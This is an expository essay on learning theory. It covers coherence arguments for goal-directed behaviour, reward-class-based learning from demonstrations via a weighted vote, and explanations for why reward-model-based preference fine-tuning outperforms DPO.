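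Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, retells the objection with a creature that only twitches on the ground. The creature maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does in each possible history of the world and 0 to everything else. This is the same construction as $r_\pi$, with whole histories in place of states. An apparent loss doesn't prove that an agent fails to maximize utility either. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but she may have wanted the trip. Shah agreed that people might well build goal-directed systems, but he said that showing this requires an argument about what people build, because the coherence theorems don't establish it.

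Critics mostly accepted the logic but disputed its importance. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) said that Shah was broadly correct but that the issue was more complex than he had made it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* called the argument technically sound but said it missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

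Grace gives the most developed reply. She argues that coherence can make some behaviour much more likely without making any behaviour impossible. She adds that an agent isn't coherent just because an outsider can rationalize its actions, since coherence is a relation between the actions and the preferences and beliefs that actually produce them. Her example is an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership at \$5 a week, upgrades to \$7 for morning classes, and then takes \$1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays \$6 for a membership without the mornings it paid extra for. Some utility function ranks this sequence highest. But if the program wants gym access and low cost, and weighs them inconsistently, both the program and its makers have a reason to correct the inconsistency. The program is then more likely to end up pursuing access and low cost consistently than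 valuing that exact series of purchases.

Grace infers that pressure towards coherence is probably also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. She concedes that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and that humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years.

I think the two positions are compatible once the class of utility functions is fixed, and a result from economics makes this precise. *Learnability and rationality of choice* (Kalai, 2003) studies *choice functions*, which pick one item from every possible menu drawn from $N$ alternatives. Kalai calls a choice function rational if a single ranking of the alternatives exists such that the function always picks the highest-ranked item on the menu. He proves that the number of examples needed to learn a rational choice function grows only in proportion to $N$.

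Ten alternatives can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, and the finite-class bound at the accuracy used above is about 181 examples. For all choice functions on ten alternatives, the bound is about 15,900. Requiring an optimizer rules out nearly all of these functions, because a single ranking must determine the choice from every menu. For example, no ranking fits a diner who picks fish over beef, but picks beef when soup is also on offer. If the score may depend on the menu, fish can be scored as a different dish when soup is available, and the diner's choices maximize that score. Every other choice function also maximizes some score of this kind, so requiring an optimizer no longer rules out any behaviour.

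Shah's example of a twitching creature depends on the freedom to score each situation separately. Grace gives reasons to expect that real agents will not use this freedom. Similarly, a bias towards simple functions makes some reward functions more likely than others without ruling any out. Either consideration can make an agent's behaviour in new situations easier to predict from its past behaviour, but neither favours the objective that people intended. An agent that heads for the right-hand end of the corridor wherever the coin lies is just as consistent as one that heads for the coin.

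## Learning from demonstrations when only the objective is simple

Writing a correct proof involves many choices that don't affect its correctness, such as variable names and the wording of each step. A learner that copies the proof has to model those choices as well as the mathematics. Joshi and colleagues ask how many demonstrations a learner needs if it only has to be correct. They prove that a simple standard of correctness is enough for learning, however complicated the demonstrator's habits are. This is probably the clearest theorem in favour of modelling objectives instead of behaviour, but the method behind it is not ordinary two-stage training.

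Joshi and colleagues study a setting where questions $x$ come from a fixed distribution $D$, and a demonstrator gives one answer $y$ to each. An unknown reward function $r_\star(x,y)$ scores each answer from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, it gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. The learner sees the questions and the demonstrator's answers but never the rewards. It succeeds if its average reward on new questions from $D$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's. Joshi and colleagues argue that this is the real problem in SFT, because a user wants one good answer and doesn't need the model to reproduce the mix of answers experts would write.

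### A simple demonstrator or a simple objective

Most theory of imitation assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small known class $\Pi$, and leaves the reward function unrestricted. Under that assumption, maximum likelihood works well. With $m$ demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator, it falls short of the optimal reward by at most about $\log|\Pi|/m$. But the assumption is strong. For mathematics homework, it would require a simple model of how particular students write their solutions.

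Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the true reward function belongs to a small known class $\mathcal{R}$, and they place no restrictions on the demonstrator. For the homework, this requires only a simple model of what makes a solution correct.

If the demonstrator always answers correctly, assuming a small reward class is weaker than assuming a small policy class. For any small policy class $\Pi$, we can pair each policy with the reward function that accepts exactly the answers that policy might give. There are at most as many of these reward functions as there are policies. One of them corresponds to the demonstrator, and a learner that scores $1-\varepsilon$ on it gives, at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the time, an answer the demonstrator might have given. Those answers are correct under the true reward function, whatever it is. So any method that handles every small reward class also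 handles every small policy class, with the same number of demonstrations.

The conversion doesn't work in the other direction, because one reward function can have an enormous number of optimal policies. In the extreme case, $\mathcal{R}$ contains a single reward function that accepts every answer to every question. A learner then needs no data to answer correctly. But if there are infinitely many questions, no finite number of demonstrations guarantees that the learner can predict the demonstrator's answers to new ones.

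### Two rewards that fit the same demonstrations

Some sensible methods can fail even when the reward class is small. Suppose each question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and $\mathcal{R}$ contains two reward functions. One, $r_0$, accepts only 0, and the other, $r_{01}$, accepts both. The true reward is $r_0$, so every demonstration shows a 0.

Both reward functions fit the data perfectly, so a learner that picks one and optimizes it may end up optimizing $r_{01}$. Both answers are optimal under $r_{01}$, so the learner may then answer 1 to every question it has not seen. More demonstrations don't help, because $r_{01}$ fits those too.

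Maximum likelihood over the optimizer class $\Pi(\mathcal{R})$ can fail in the same way. The likelihood depends only on a policy's answers to the questions in the data, so a policy that answers 0 on those questions and 1 on all others ties for the highest likelihood. With 10,000 equally likely questions and 100 demonstrations, such a policy is right at most 1% of the time.

Both failures happen only if the method makes an unlucky choice among tied options. A neural network trained only on zeros would almost certainly output 0. The example therefore proves that these methods come with no guarantee, but it doesn't show that they fail in practice.

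One natural fix is to prefer the reward function that accepts fewer answers. Maximum likelihood does this automatically if we allow only one policy for each reward function, the one that chooses uniformly among the accepted answers. The policy for $r_0$ gives each demonstration probability 1, while the policy for $r_{01}$ gives it probability 1/2, so maximum likelihood picks $r_0$.

Joshi and colleagues show that this repair can also fail, even with a single question. Suppose one reward function accepts 100 answers, the true one accepts 101, and they share only one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. Maximum likelihood selects the reward function with 100 answers, because its policy gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1/100 rather than 1/101. That policy is right 1% of the time, however many demonstrations it has seen. A policy that memorized the demonstrated answer would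 always be right, so the restriction to one policy per reward function causes the failure here.

In both examples, a learner can succeed without finding out which of the two reward functions is true. It only has to give an answer that is acceptable under both.

### A weighted vote

The simplest way to look for such an answer is a majority vote. The learner discards every reward function that rejects a demonstration, then gives the answer that most of the remaining functions accept. This solves both examples, but it can learn very slowly.

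Suppose there are 500 questions with possible answers 0 and 1, and the true reward function accepts only 1. Another 1,000 reward functions accept 0 on every question. They form 500 pairs, and each pair also accepts 1 on every question except one, which is different for each pair. On the first question, 0 gets 1,000 votes and 1 gets 999, so the learner wrongly answers 0. The demonstration then eliminates only the two reward functions that reject 1 on that question. On the next question the vote is 998 to 997, and the learner is wrong again. This continues until the learner has gotten all 500 questions wrong.

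Joshi and colleagues' algorithm fixes this by weighting the votes. Every reward function starts with a weight $w(r)$ of 1. When question $x_t$ arrives, the learner gives the answer with the largest total weight behind it,

$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} w(r)\, r(x_t, y).$$

It then sees the demonstrated answer $y_t$ and updates every weight:

$$w(r) \leftarrow \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } r \text{ rejects } y_t, \\ w(r) & \text{if } r \text{ accepts both } y_t \text{ and } \hat{y}_t, \\ 2\,w(r) & \text{if } r \text{ accepts } y_t \text{ but rejects } \hat{y}_t. \end{cases}$$

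The doubling is new. The learner never finds out whether its own answer was right, since the demonstration may just be a different correct answer. So it doubles the weight of every remaining reward function under which its answer would be wrong, in case that function is the true one.

In the two-reward example, the answer 0 starts with a total weight of 2 and the answer 1 with a weight of 1. The learner answers 0, and the demonstration is also 0. Both reward functions accept 0, so neither weight changes. The learner keeps answering 0 to every question, seen or unseen, and makes no mistakes. At the end of training, it still gives $r_0$ and $r_{01}$ equal weight.

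In the example with 500 questions, the true reward function's weight doubles after the first mistake, and the second vote is a tie at 998. If the learner breaks the tie the wrong way, the weight doubles again to 4, and the correct answer wins every later vote, so the learner makes at most two mistakes instead of 500.

In general, if some reward function in $\mathcal{R}$ accepts every demonstration, the learner makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes as judged by that function. On each question, let $A$ be the total weight of the reward functions that accept the demonstrated answer but reject the learner's, and let $B$ be the total weight of those that accept the learner's answer but reject the demonstrated one. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so $B \ge A$. The update adds $A$ to the total by doubling and removes at least $B$, so the total never rises above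 its starting value of $|\mathcal{R}|$. The weight of the function that accepts every demonstration never drops to zero, and it doubles with every mistake. After $M$ mistakes it is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the total, so $2^M \le |\mathcal{R}|$ and $M \le \log_2|\mathcal{R}|$.

### From few mistakes to a good policy

This bound counts mistakes made during training. To get a policy for new questions, the learner saves the rule it used in each of the $m$ rounds. For each new question, it picks one of these rules at random and uses it to answer.

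With about a million reward functions ($2^{20}$), the learner makes at most 20 mistakes, however long training lasts. After 400 demonstrations, the recorded rules therefore have an average error rate of at most 20/400, or 5%, in expectation. For a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$, the number of demonstrations must grow in proportion to $(\log|\mathcal{R}| + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$. This has the same form as the finite-class bound but counts reward functions instead of policies. It does not depend on the number of correct answers to each question.

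A demonstrator who sometimes errs requires a gentler update, because one bad demonstration would otherwise eliminate the true reward function. The general version multiplies each weight by

$$(1+\gamma)^{\,r(x_t,*) - r(x_t,\hat{y}_t)}\,(1-\gamma)^{\,r(x_t,*) - r(x_t,y_t)},$$

where $r(x_t,*)$ is the best score available on that question and $\gamma$ sets the size of the step. A reward function gains weight in proportion to the learner's shortfall under it and loses weight in proportion to the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator falls short of the best possible average reward by at most $\Delta$, the learner's loss relative to the demonstrator is at most of order

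$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta \log|\mathcal{R}|}{m}} + \frac{\log|\mathcal{R}|}{m}.$$

If the demonstrator is optimal, the first term is zero, and halving the error takes twice as many demonstrations. If the demonstrator is poor, halving the error takes about four times as many.

Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that no learner restricted to a single answer can avoid this slower rate in general. Their example has one question and two answers, of which one is right, and a demonstrator who picks the right one 52% of the time. To come within one percentage point of the demonstrator, a learner has to work out which answer is slightly more common, and that takes thousands of demonstrations. If the learner may return two answers and keep the better score, it can simply return both. Chakraborty and Ma show that with two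 or more answers the faster rate holds for every demonstrator, however poor. (The comparison favours the learner a little, since the demonstrator still gets only one answer.)

### Hedging among objectives

Ordinary two-stage training optimizes a policy against one fitted reward model, whereas the weighted vote optimizes, in each round, a weighted sum of all the remaining reward functions. This sum need not belong to $\mathcal{R}$. In the two-reward example, it is proportional to a function that gives the answer 0 a score of 1 and the answer 1 a score of one half. Neither $r_0$ nor $r_{01}$ assigns these scores, but this function makes 0 the only best answer without settling which of the two reward functions is true.

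The policy in a given round may not be optimal for any single member of $\mathcal{R}$ either. Suppose there are three questions and three reward functions. Each reward function accepts only $b$ on one question, a different question for each function, and only $a$ on the other two. With equal weights, $a$ wins the vote on every question by two to one. The resulting policy always answers $a$, so it gets one question wrong under each reward function and is not optimal for any of them.

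The algorithm is therefore an improper learner relative to $\Pi(\mathcal{R})$, as Joshi and colleagues note. They also give a proper method, but the number of demonstrations in its guarantee grows with $|\mathcal{R}|$ rather than $\log|\mathcal{R}|$. For a neural network, that number grows exponentially with the number of parameters. They leave open whether any proper method can do as well as the weighted vote.

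This result is in tension with Swamy and colleagues' view that two-stage training works by limiting the search to policies that optimize simple reward functions. In Joshi and colleagues' setting, assuming that the objective is simple reduces the data needed, but the method that achieves this goes outside that set of policies. It saves data by modelling rewards and hedging among them. A learner that commits to one reward function that fits the demonstrations is not guaranteed the same saving.

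Hedging of this kind is older than language models. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) treats learning from an expert as a game between two players. One player chooses a policy, and the other chooses a reward function, a weighted average of $k$ known features, to make that policy look as bad as possible compared with the expert. In each round, the algorithm computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. After the last round, it picks one of the policies it computed at random and follows that policy throughout.

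The number of rounds Syed and Schapire's method needs grows only with $\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of features, compared with $k \ln k$ for the earlier method of Abbeel and Ng. Abbeel and Ng's method matches the expert's feature totals, so it reproduces the expert's faults. Syed and Schapire's method can do better than the expert because it assumes that people have already said which features are good and which are bad. If some policy collects more of every good feature than the expert does, it is better whatever the true weights are. The improvement depends on what people specified about the features in advance, which no demonstration could have supplied.

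Their class of rewards already includes every weighted average of the features, so each round's policy is optimal for some reward in the class. Whether hedging takes the learner outside the optimizer class therefore depends on how the reward class is defined. Joshi and colleagues believe the 2007 analysis carries over to their setting with the slower rate, where halving the error requires four times as much data, even with a perfect demonstrator.

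*Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) adjusts the policy gradually instead of reweighting the rewards. Its method uses *Q-functions*, which give the expected total reward from taking an action and then following a certain policy. In each round, the method finds the Q-function that rates the demonstrator's actions highest relative to the current policy's, then makes the actions that score well under it more likely. This method, too, returns the policy from a randomly chosen round.

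The method handles tasks with many steps and needs neither a model of the dynamics nor a simple demonstrator. But it assumes that a known class contains the Q-function of every possible policy. For general classes, its guarantee requires a number of demonstrations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$. Joshi and colleagues estimate that in their one-step setting this number would also grow with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and therefore with the length of a text.

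### Larger classes and longer tasks

The weighted vote keeps a separate weight for every reward function, and a neural network can express too many of them for a plain implementation to be feasible. Joshi and colleagues suggest looking for workable approximations, but leave open whether one could replace maximum likelihood in SFT.

An infinite reward class is less of an obstacle in principle. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) extends the algorithm to an infinite list of reward functions by letting their starting weights differ. If the starting weights add up to 1 and the true reward function starts at $w$, the doubling argument allows at most $\log_2(1/w)$ mistakes. A learner could therefore give simple objectives larger starting weights, which would lower this limit if the true objective is simple.

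Other infinite classes are impossible to learn from demonstrations. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers, 1, 2 and 3. One standard of correctness accepts 2 and 3 on every question. Each of the others accepts 1 on every question, plus either 2 or 3 depending on the question, and they differ in which questions get which. Suppose the demonstrator never answers 1. The learner can't tell whether 1 is always right or always wrong. If 1 is right, the learner also can't predict whether 2 or 3 is the other right answer to a new question. No number of demonstrations resolves this, but a single yes-or-no check on the answer 1 would let the learner answer every later question correctly, with 1 if the check succeeded or 2 if it failed.

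Hanneke and colleagues also prove a general result for tasks with a finite set of answers, of which at most $\ell$ are correct on any question. A class of standards is learnable from demonstrations exactly when a learner shown complete lists of correct answers could learn the overlaps between its members, meaning the answers that up to $\ell+1$ standards all accept. An answer in such an overlap is a valid demonstration for each standard involved, so any learner that sees only such answers has to hedge by satisfying all of those standards, whatever algorithm it uses.

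Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove that in tasks with several steps, a simple reward function is not enough in general when actions affect later states and the learner does not know the dynamics. They assume instead that the learner can represent the expert's Q-function. Their algorithm then succeeds if it can ask the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches. They also show that any method using only recorded demonstrations needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the expert's policy class. For such tasks, the advantage of modelling the objective therefore depends on having more than recorded demonstrations.

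This problem does not arise for text when the learner treats a whole answer as a single action, but the learner must then search over all possible answers in every round. Viano and colleagues show that a learner with access to the expert and a suitable class of Q-functions can choose one token at a time instead.

### New questions from the same source

Like the finite-class bound, Joshi and colleagues' guarantee covers only new questions from the training distribution $D$. Inferring a 5% error rate from 20 mistakes in 400 rounds relies on this restriction, because each training question, when it arrives, must be a fair sample of later questions.

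The mistake bound is more general because it holds for any sequence of questions, even one that an adversary chooses, as long as a correct demonstration follows each answer. In the corridor with the coin, suppose each step is a question and there are two candidate reward functions, one for stepping towards the coin and one for stepping right. While the coin stays on square 10, both accept the same steps and keep equal weights. When the coin moves to square 1 and the walker stands on square 5, each direction gets one vote. No step satisfies both reward functions, so the walker cannot hedge. If it steps right and a demonstrator then steps left, the wrong reward function is eliminated and the walker makes no further mistakes. Without that demonstration, its direction still depends on how it breaks the tie.

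## Preference fine-tuning with and without a separate reward model

Developers of language models usually commit to a single reward model instead of hedging with a weighted vote. No theorem so far shows that this is better than DPO, which is simpler and cheaper, but two-stage training has generally produced better models. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues conclude that it also needs less data than DPO.

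### Why the reward model should make no difference

The success of two-stage training is puzzling because, by the data processing inequality, a reward model cannot add information to the comparisons it was trained on. Sampling new answers from the policy and scoring them with the reward model adds no human judgement either.

Swamy and colleagues turn the puzzle into a theorem. They suppose that the reward class consists of exactly the functions $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ for policies $\pi$ in $\Pi$. Let $\hat r$ be the reward function with the highest Bradley-Terry likelihood on the comparisons, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that direct fitting returns, which is the one whose log-probabilities have the highest likelihood. Then

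$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{H}(\pi),$$

where $\mathbb{H}(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The right-hand side is the second stage of RLHF, with an entropy bonus instead of a penalty for leaving the reference model. So the two methods return the same policy.

The proof is short. Both methods maximize the same likelihood over the same functions, so $\hat r$ must equal $\log \hat\pi$. The second stage then maximizes the average of $\log \hat\pi(y) - \log \pi(y)$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. This average is zero if $\pi = \hat\pi$ and negative for every other policy, so the second stage recovers $\hat\pi$.

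The theorem assumes perfect optimization and a unique best solution. A companion result covers DPO with a reference model, but also requires $\Pi$ to contain the policies that would fit best if the policy class were unrestricted. The paper has a similar result for SPIN, which learns from demonstrations by training a model to prefer expert answers to its own samples. With a linear loss, the average SPIN update is identical to the SFT update. The model's own samples contribute nothing on average because the probabilities of all answers add up to one whatever the parameters are.

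### The same comparisons, ten points apart

To see where the theory fails, Swamy and colleagues trained open language models from the Pythia family, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize forum posts. They first trained each model with SFT on about 117,000 summaries. The policy and the reward model both started from this checkpoint and learned from the same 93,000 or so human comparisons. The reward model differed only in its last layer, which outputs one score instead of a probability for each token.

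The direct method ran DPO on the human comparisons ("offline DPO"). The two-stage method sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on pairs made of the top and bottom summaries ("online DPO"). Both methods used the same optimizer and settings, so they differed only in their training pairs. GPT-4o then judged the summaries of 600 posts.

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when both methods had only a fraction of the comparisons. Training offline DPO for a second pass over the human data did not close the gap. Applying a round of online DPO to a model already trained with offline DPO improved it further, without any new human judgements. The model also improved on the training objective, so the gain was not just an artifact of using GPT-4o as the judge.

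This comparison is unusually clean, but it tests a mild version of the second stage. The policy generated all its samples in one batch before training, whereas full reinforcement learning keeps sampling as the policy changes.

### Explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues consider six explanations and find evidence against five of them.

A model may learn more from feedback on answers it would actually give. Swamy and colleagues object that this feedback comes from a reward model fitted to the old comparisons, and that one could in principle compute the best policy from that reward model without sampling any answers. Their objection shows that the samples contain no new information, but the samples could still help a training run of limited length.

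Offline methods can control the policy's behaviour only on answers in the dataset, so the policy may drift from the reference model elsewhere. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. But in earlier work an explicit penalty for drifting did not close the gap completely, and some offline methods do well without a reference model. Swamy and colleagues also used the same form of regularization for both methods in their own experiments.

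**Easier optimization.** Both methods used the same optimizer, which rules out the simplest version of this idea. A subtler version is that redundant data can make a solution easier to compute, just as extra filled squares make a Sudoku easier even if the original ones already determine the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of training pairs for online DPO by adding posts from the SFT dataset, but the win rate barely changed.

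Reward models might benefit more than policies do from varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the preferred ones. Online DPO still improved on the offline DPO model it started from.

On the narrow dataset, online DPO only matched offline DPO when it started from the SFT model. Swamy and colleagues call this unsurprising, because the method was relabelling the same kind of samples. But if online DPO's advantage came entirely from learning a simple reward model, it should have survived, since the task was the same. The difference was that the offline pairs now came from the policy's own distribution. The advantage returned when the samples came instead from the model that had already been through DPO. This pattern fits the explanation based on the model's own answers at least as well as the one Swamy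 and colleagues prefer.

**Better extrapolation by reward models.** To test this, Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of scorer from the same starting model: an ordinary reward model, a policy whose log-probabilities served as the score, and the reward implied by DPO, which also involves the reference model. On held-out human comparisons, the ordinary reward model was the most accurate and the DPO version the least. They then used each scorer to pick the best of $N$ summaries sampled from the SFT or DPO model. As $N$ grew, the order of the three scorers came to match their order on the held-out comparisons.

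Swamy and colleagues describe these sampled summaries as out of distribution because they come from a different source than the summaries people compared, but the posts and the task were the same. The test shows that the ordinary reward model, which was more accurate on familiar comparisons, was also better at judging the model's own text. It doesn't show whether a reward model would reflect people's values in a new kind of situation, or why the ordinary reward model was more accurate on familiar comparisons.

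### Searching only the policies that suit a simple objective

Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation, the proper-learning hypothesis, applies to tasks with a *generation-verification gap*, where judging an answer is simpler than producing a good one. They argue that on these tasks two-stage training searches only the policies that are soft-optimal for some simple reward function, $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$, while offline DPO searches all of $\Pi$.

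They support the idea with another theorem. Let $\hat r_{\text{sim}}$ be the reward function in $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ that best fits the comparisons, and let $\hat\pi_{\text{rlhf}}$ be the policy that the second stage computes from it. Let $\hat\pi_{\text{sim}}$ be the policy we would get by fitting the comparisons directly while considering only policies in $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$. Then $\hat\pi_{\text{rlhf}} = \hat\pi_{\text{sim}}$, provided that

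- the policy class can express the soft-optimal policy for $\hat r_{\text{sim}}$ exactly, and
- the log-probabilities of $\hat\pi_{\text{sim}}$, read as a reward function, belong to $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$.

The proof is by contradiction. Under the condition on the policy class, $\hat\pi_{\text{rlhf}}$ fits the comparisons exactly as well as $\hat r_{\text{sim}}$. If $\hat\pi_{\text{sim}}$ were a different policy, it would fit them better. The log-probabilities of $\hat\pi_{\text{sim}}$ would then be in $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ and fit better than $\hat r_{\text{sim}}$, which is impossible because $\hat r_{\text{sim}}$ is the best fit in that class.

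This establishes that two-stage training is equivalent to a restricted direct search. But the proof works for any set of reward functions, simple or not, so it does not show whether the restriction saves data. It also does not show that training a network on comparisons finds a simple reward function. Those parts of the explanation depend on the experiments. The proof also assumes that the policy network can express the optimal policy perfectly, which is awkward because the explanation is meant for tasks where that policy is complicated.

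### What a policy's logits have to represent

If every reward function corresponds to a policy and every policy to a reward function, it may seem odd that one could be harder to learn than the other. Swamy and colleagues trace the difference to the *logits*, the numbers a language model assigns to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For a soft-optimal policy, the logit of token $a$ after text $s$ is, up to a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities, the soft Q-function

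$$Q_r(s,a) = \log \sum_{y} \exp\big(r(y)\big),$$

where the sum covers every complete answer $y$ that begins with $s$ followed by $a$. The reward function only has to score a finished answer. The logit has to sum up all the ways the answer might still end.

For example, suppose an answer has two tokens. The first is A or B, and ten tokens can follow either one. One answer that begins with A scores 3 and the other nine score 0, while all ten answers that begin with B score 1. The logit for A is $\ln(e^3 + 9) \approx 3.37$ and the logit for B is $\ln(10e) \approx 3.30$, so the policy starts with A about 52% of the time. If twenty tokens could follow B and all twenty answers scored 1, the logit for B would rise to 4.00 and the policy would start with A 35% of the time. A reward model could keep using the same scoring rule, but a policy would have to learn new logits.

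One can get a policy's reward function by taking logarithms, but getting the policy from a reward function requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Swamy and colleagues argue that because DPO fits log-probabilities, it learns a Q-function, which is as hard to learn as the policy itself. Their argument is open to dispute, because a policy can rank two answers correctly even if it would almost never produce either.

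### Two tasks where the advantage should disappear

If this explanation is right, two-stage training should lose its advantage when judging outputs is no simpler than producing them. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

They first simplified the policy by asking for two-word summaries. When an answer is a single action, nothing comes after it, so the Q-function equals the reward function and the two are equally easy to learn. Two-word summaries come close to this single-action case. GPT-4o wrote the summaries, ranked them and judged the results. A round of online DPO improved on offline DPO by only about one point.

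A further experiment made the reward more complicated by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that roughly counts how many words of a reference summary appear in the model's summary in the right order. To score a summary, a reward model would need to have learned the reference summary for each post. A model that had learned the references could write them out, so judging a summary would be about as hard as writing one. Online DPO did not improve the score, but another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so there was still room to improve.

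Successful predictions like these are stronger evidence than an explanation made up afterwards, but other explanations would have predicted much the same. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries, so the offline data cover more of them and the model's own samples add less. If the reward model could not learn ROUGE-L, optimizing against that model would have been pointless under any explanation. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found the least evidence against their explanation, and they present the tests as failed attempts to falsify it.

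The constant gap of 10 to 12 points is harder to interpret. If the only benefit of two-stage training is that it needs less data, its advantage should vanish once there is enough data. Swamy and colleagues agree, and suggest that summarization would need far more comparisons than they had. They may be right, but we would also expect a constant gap if the policy network cannot represent the best policy, however much data it gets.

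### When a class leaves out the truth

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, study that possibility. They imagine unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, and ask which method ends up with the better policy. They measure quality by the true reward, minus the usual penalty for leaving the reference model. The answer depends on what each class contains:

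| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the best policy | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | A tie if the two classes match; otherwise either can win |

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example in which DPO goes wrong solely because the policy class is too narrow. Three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can only make the first answer more likely by making the second, which is the best, less likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer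 and the third. DPO then raises $\theta$ to match people's preference for the first over the third. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 2, it settles near $\theta = 0.5$. The probability of the best answer falls from 33% to 19%, and the average reward falls from the untrained policy's 2 to about 1.88.

The comparisons in this example are unlimited and follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A separate reward model could learn all three rewards from them, and the second stage would then lower $\theta$. Collecting comparisons from the current policy doesn't always help DPO either. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which DPO still does worse than RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to narrow the gap between them.

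For language models, they think a policy class is more likely to be too narrow than a reward class of the same size. The policy has to represent the Q-function, which combines the reward with the reference model's behavior at every token. The case where the reward class is too narrow matters just as much, though. A reward model's simplicity is supposed to save data, but it can also leave the model unable to represent something that people's preferences depend on. RLHF then optimizes the wrong objective even with unlimited data, while DPO can still find the right policy.

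Shi and colleagues tested these cases on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They restricted a model class by freezing part of the network during training. RLHF did better with a restricted policy and a perfect reward model, and online DPO did better with a restricted reward model and an unrestricted policy. With both restricted, online DPO again did better, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model. The results match the table, but the perfect reward model was the same model that defined the true reward, and no developer has access to such a model.

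### How much data a sparse reward can save

Shi and colleagues also prove that a gap can exist when both classes contain the truth but data are limited. In their example, an answer has two tokens, and $d$ numerical features describe each choice. The true reward is sparse. It depends on only $k$ features of the first token and one feature of the pair, so a reward model has only a few weights to estimate. The policy's logit for the first token must also reflect the value of everything that might follow, which in this example depends on many features.

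When only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward, a reward model trained on $n$ comparisons can reach an error of order $k \log d / n$, while the error of any DPO estimate is at least of order $d/n$. Error here means the average squared mistake in the difference between two answers' rewards. If $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, then $k \log d$ is about 92, so, ignoring constants, the reward model's error is about 109 times smaller. To reach an error of 0.0001, the reward model needs about 920,000 comparisons and DPO needs 100 million.

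Two restrictions in the proof limit this result. The lower bound for DPO only applies once $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, which is also 100 million. And the reward model reaches the faster rate only with a method that searches for the best set of $k$ features among about $3 \times 10^{33}$ possible sets. For a computationally efficient method, the guaranteed error is of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. At 100 million comparisons that is about 0.001, ten times larger than the error for DPO, though this is an upper bound and the efficient method may well do better in practice. So the theorem proves that the data contain enough information for a large saving, but not that a practical algorithm can extract it.

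The error is also measured only on the pairs of answers in the dataset, so the saving in data applies to familiar comparisons. As in the two-word test, the gap depends on answers having more than one step. Shi and colleagues note that if the whole answer is a single choice and both models are linear, the reward model and the policy have the same parameters to learn, and neither needs more data than the other.

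In experiments with GPT-2 and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models did better than DPO as the data became scarcer, which agrees with the theory's general direction. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to motivate a new training method, but warns that the theory's strongest results rest on stylized constructions and shouldn't be read as a general case for reward models.

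### Replications and rival explanations

The closest replication is by Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They also used Pythia models and started the policy and reward model from the same checkpoint, but they used conversations from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. A larger model supplied the "true" preferences and judged the results. Offline DPO had an average win rate of 63.3%, and three rounds of online DPO reached 72.7%.

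They then added an intermediate method that fits a reward model but uses it only to replace the yes-or-no labels on the existing pairs with probabilities. A close call might become 55% instead of a clear win. The policy trains on a mixture of the old and new labels, with no new samples and no search for the policy that maximizes the reward. Its win rate was 68.0%, which closed about half of the gap. This is good evidence that the reward model extracts something useful from the comparisons, and it counts against the idea that the whole benefit comes from restricting the policy to optimizers of a simple reward.

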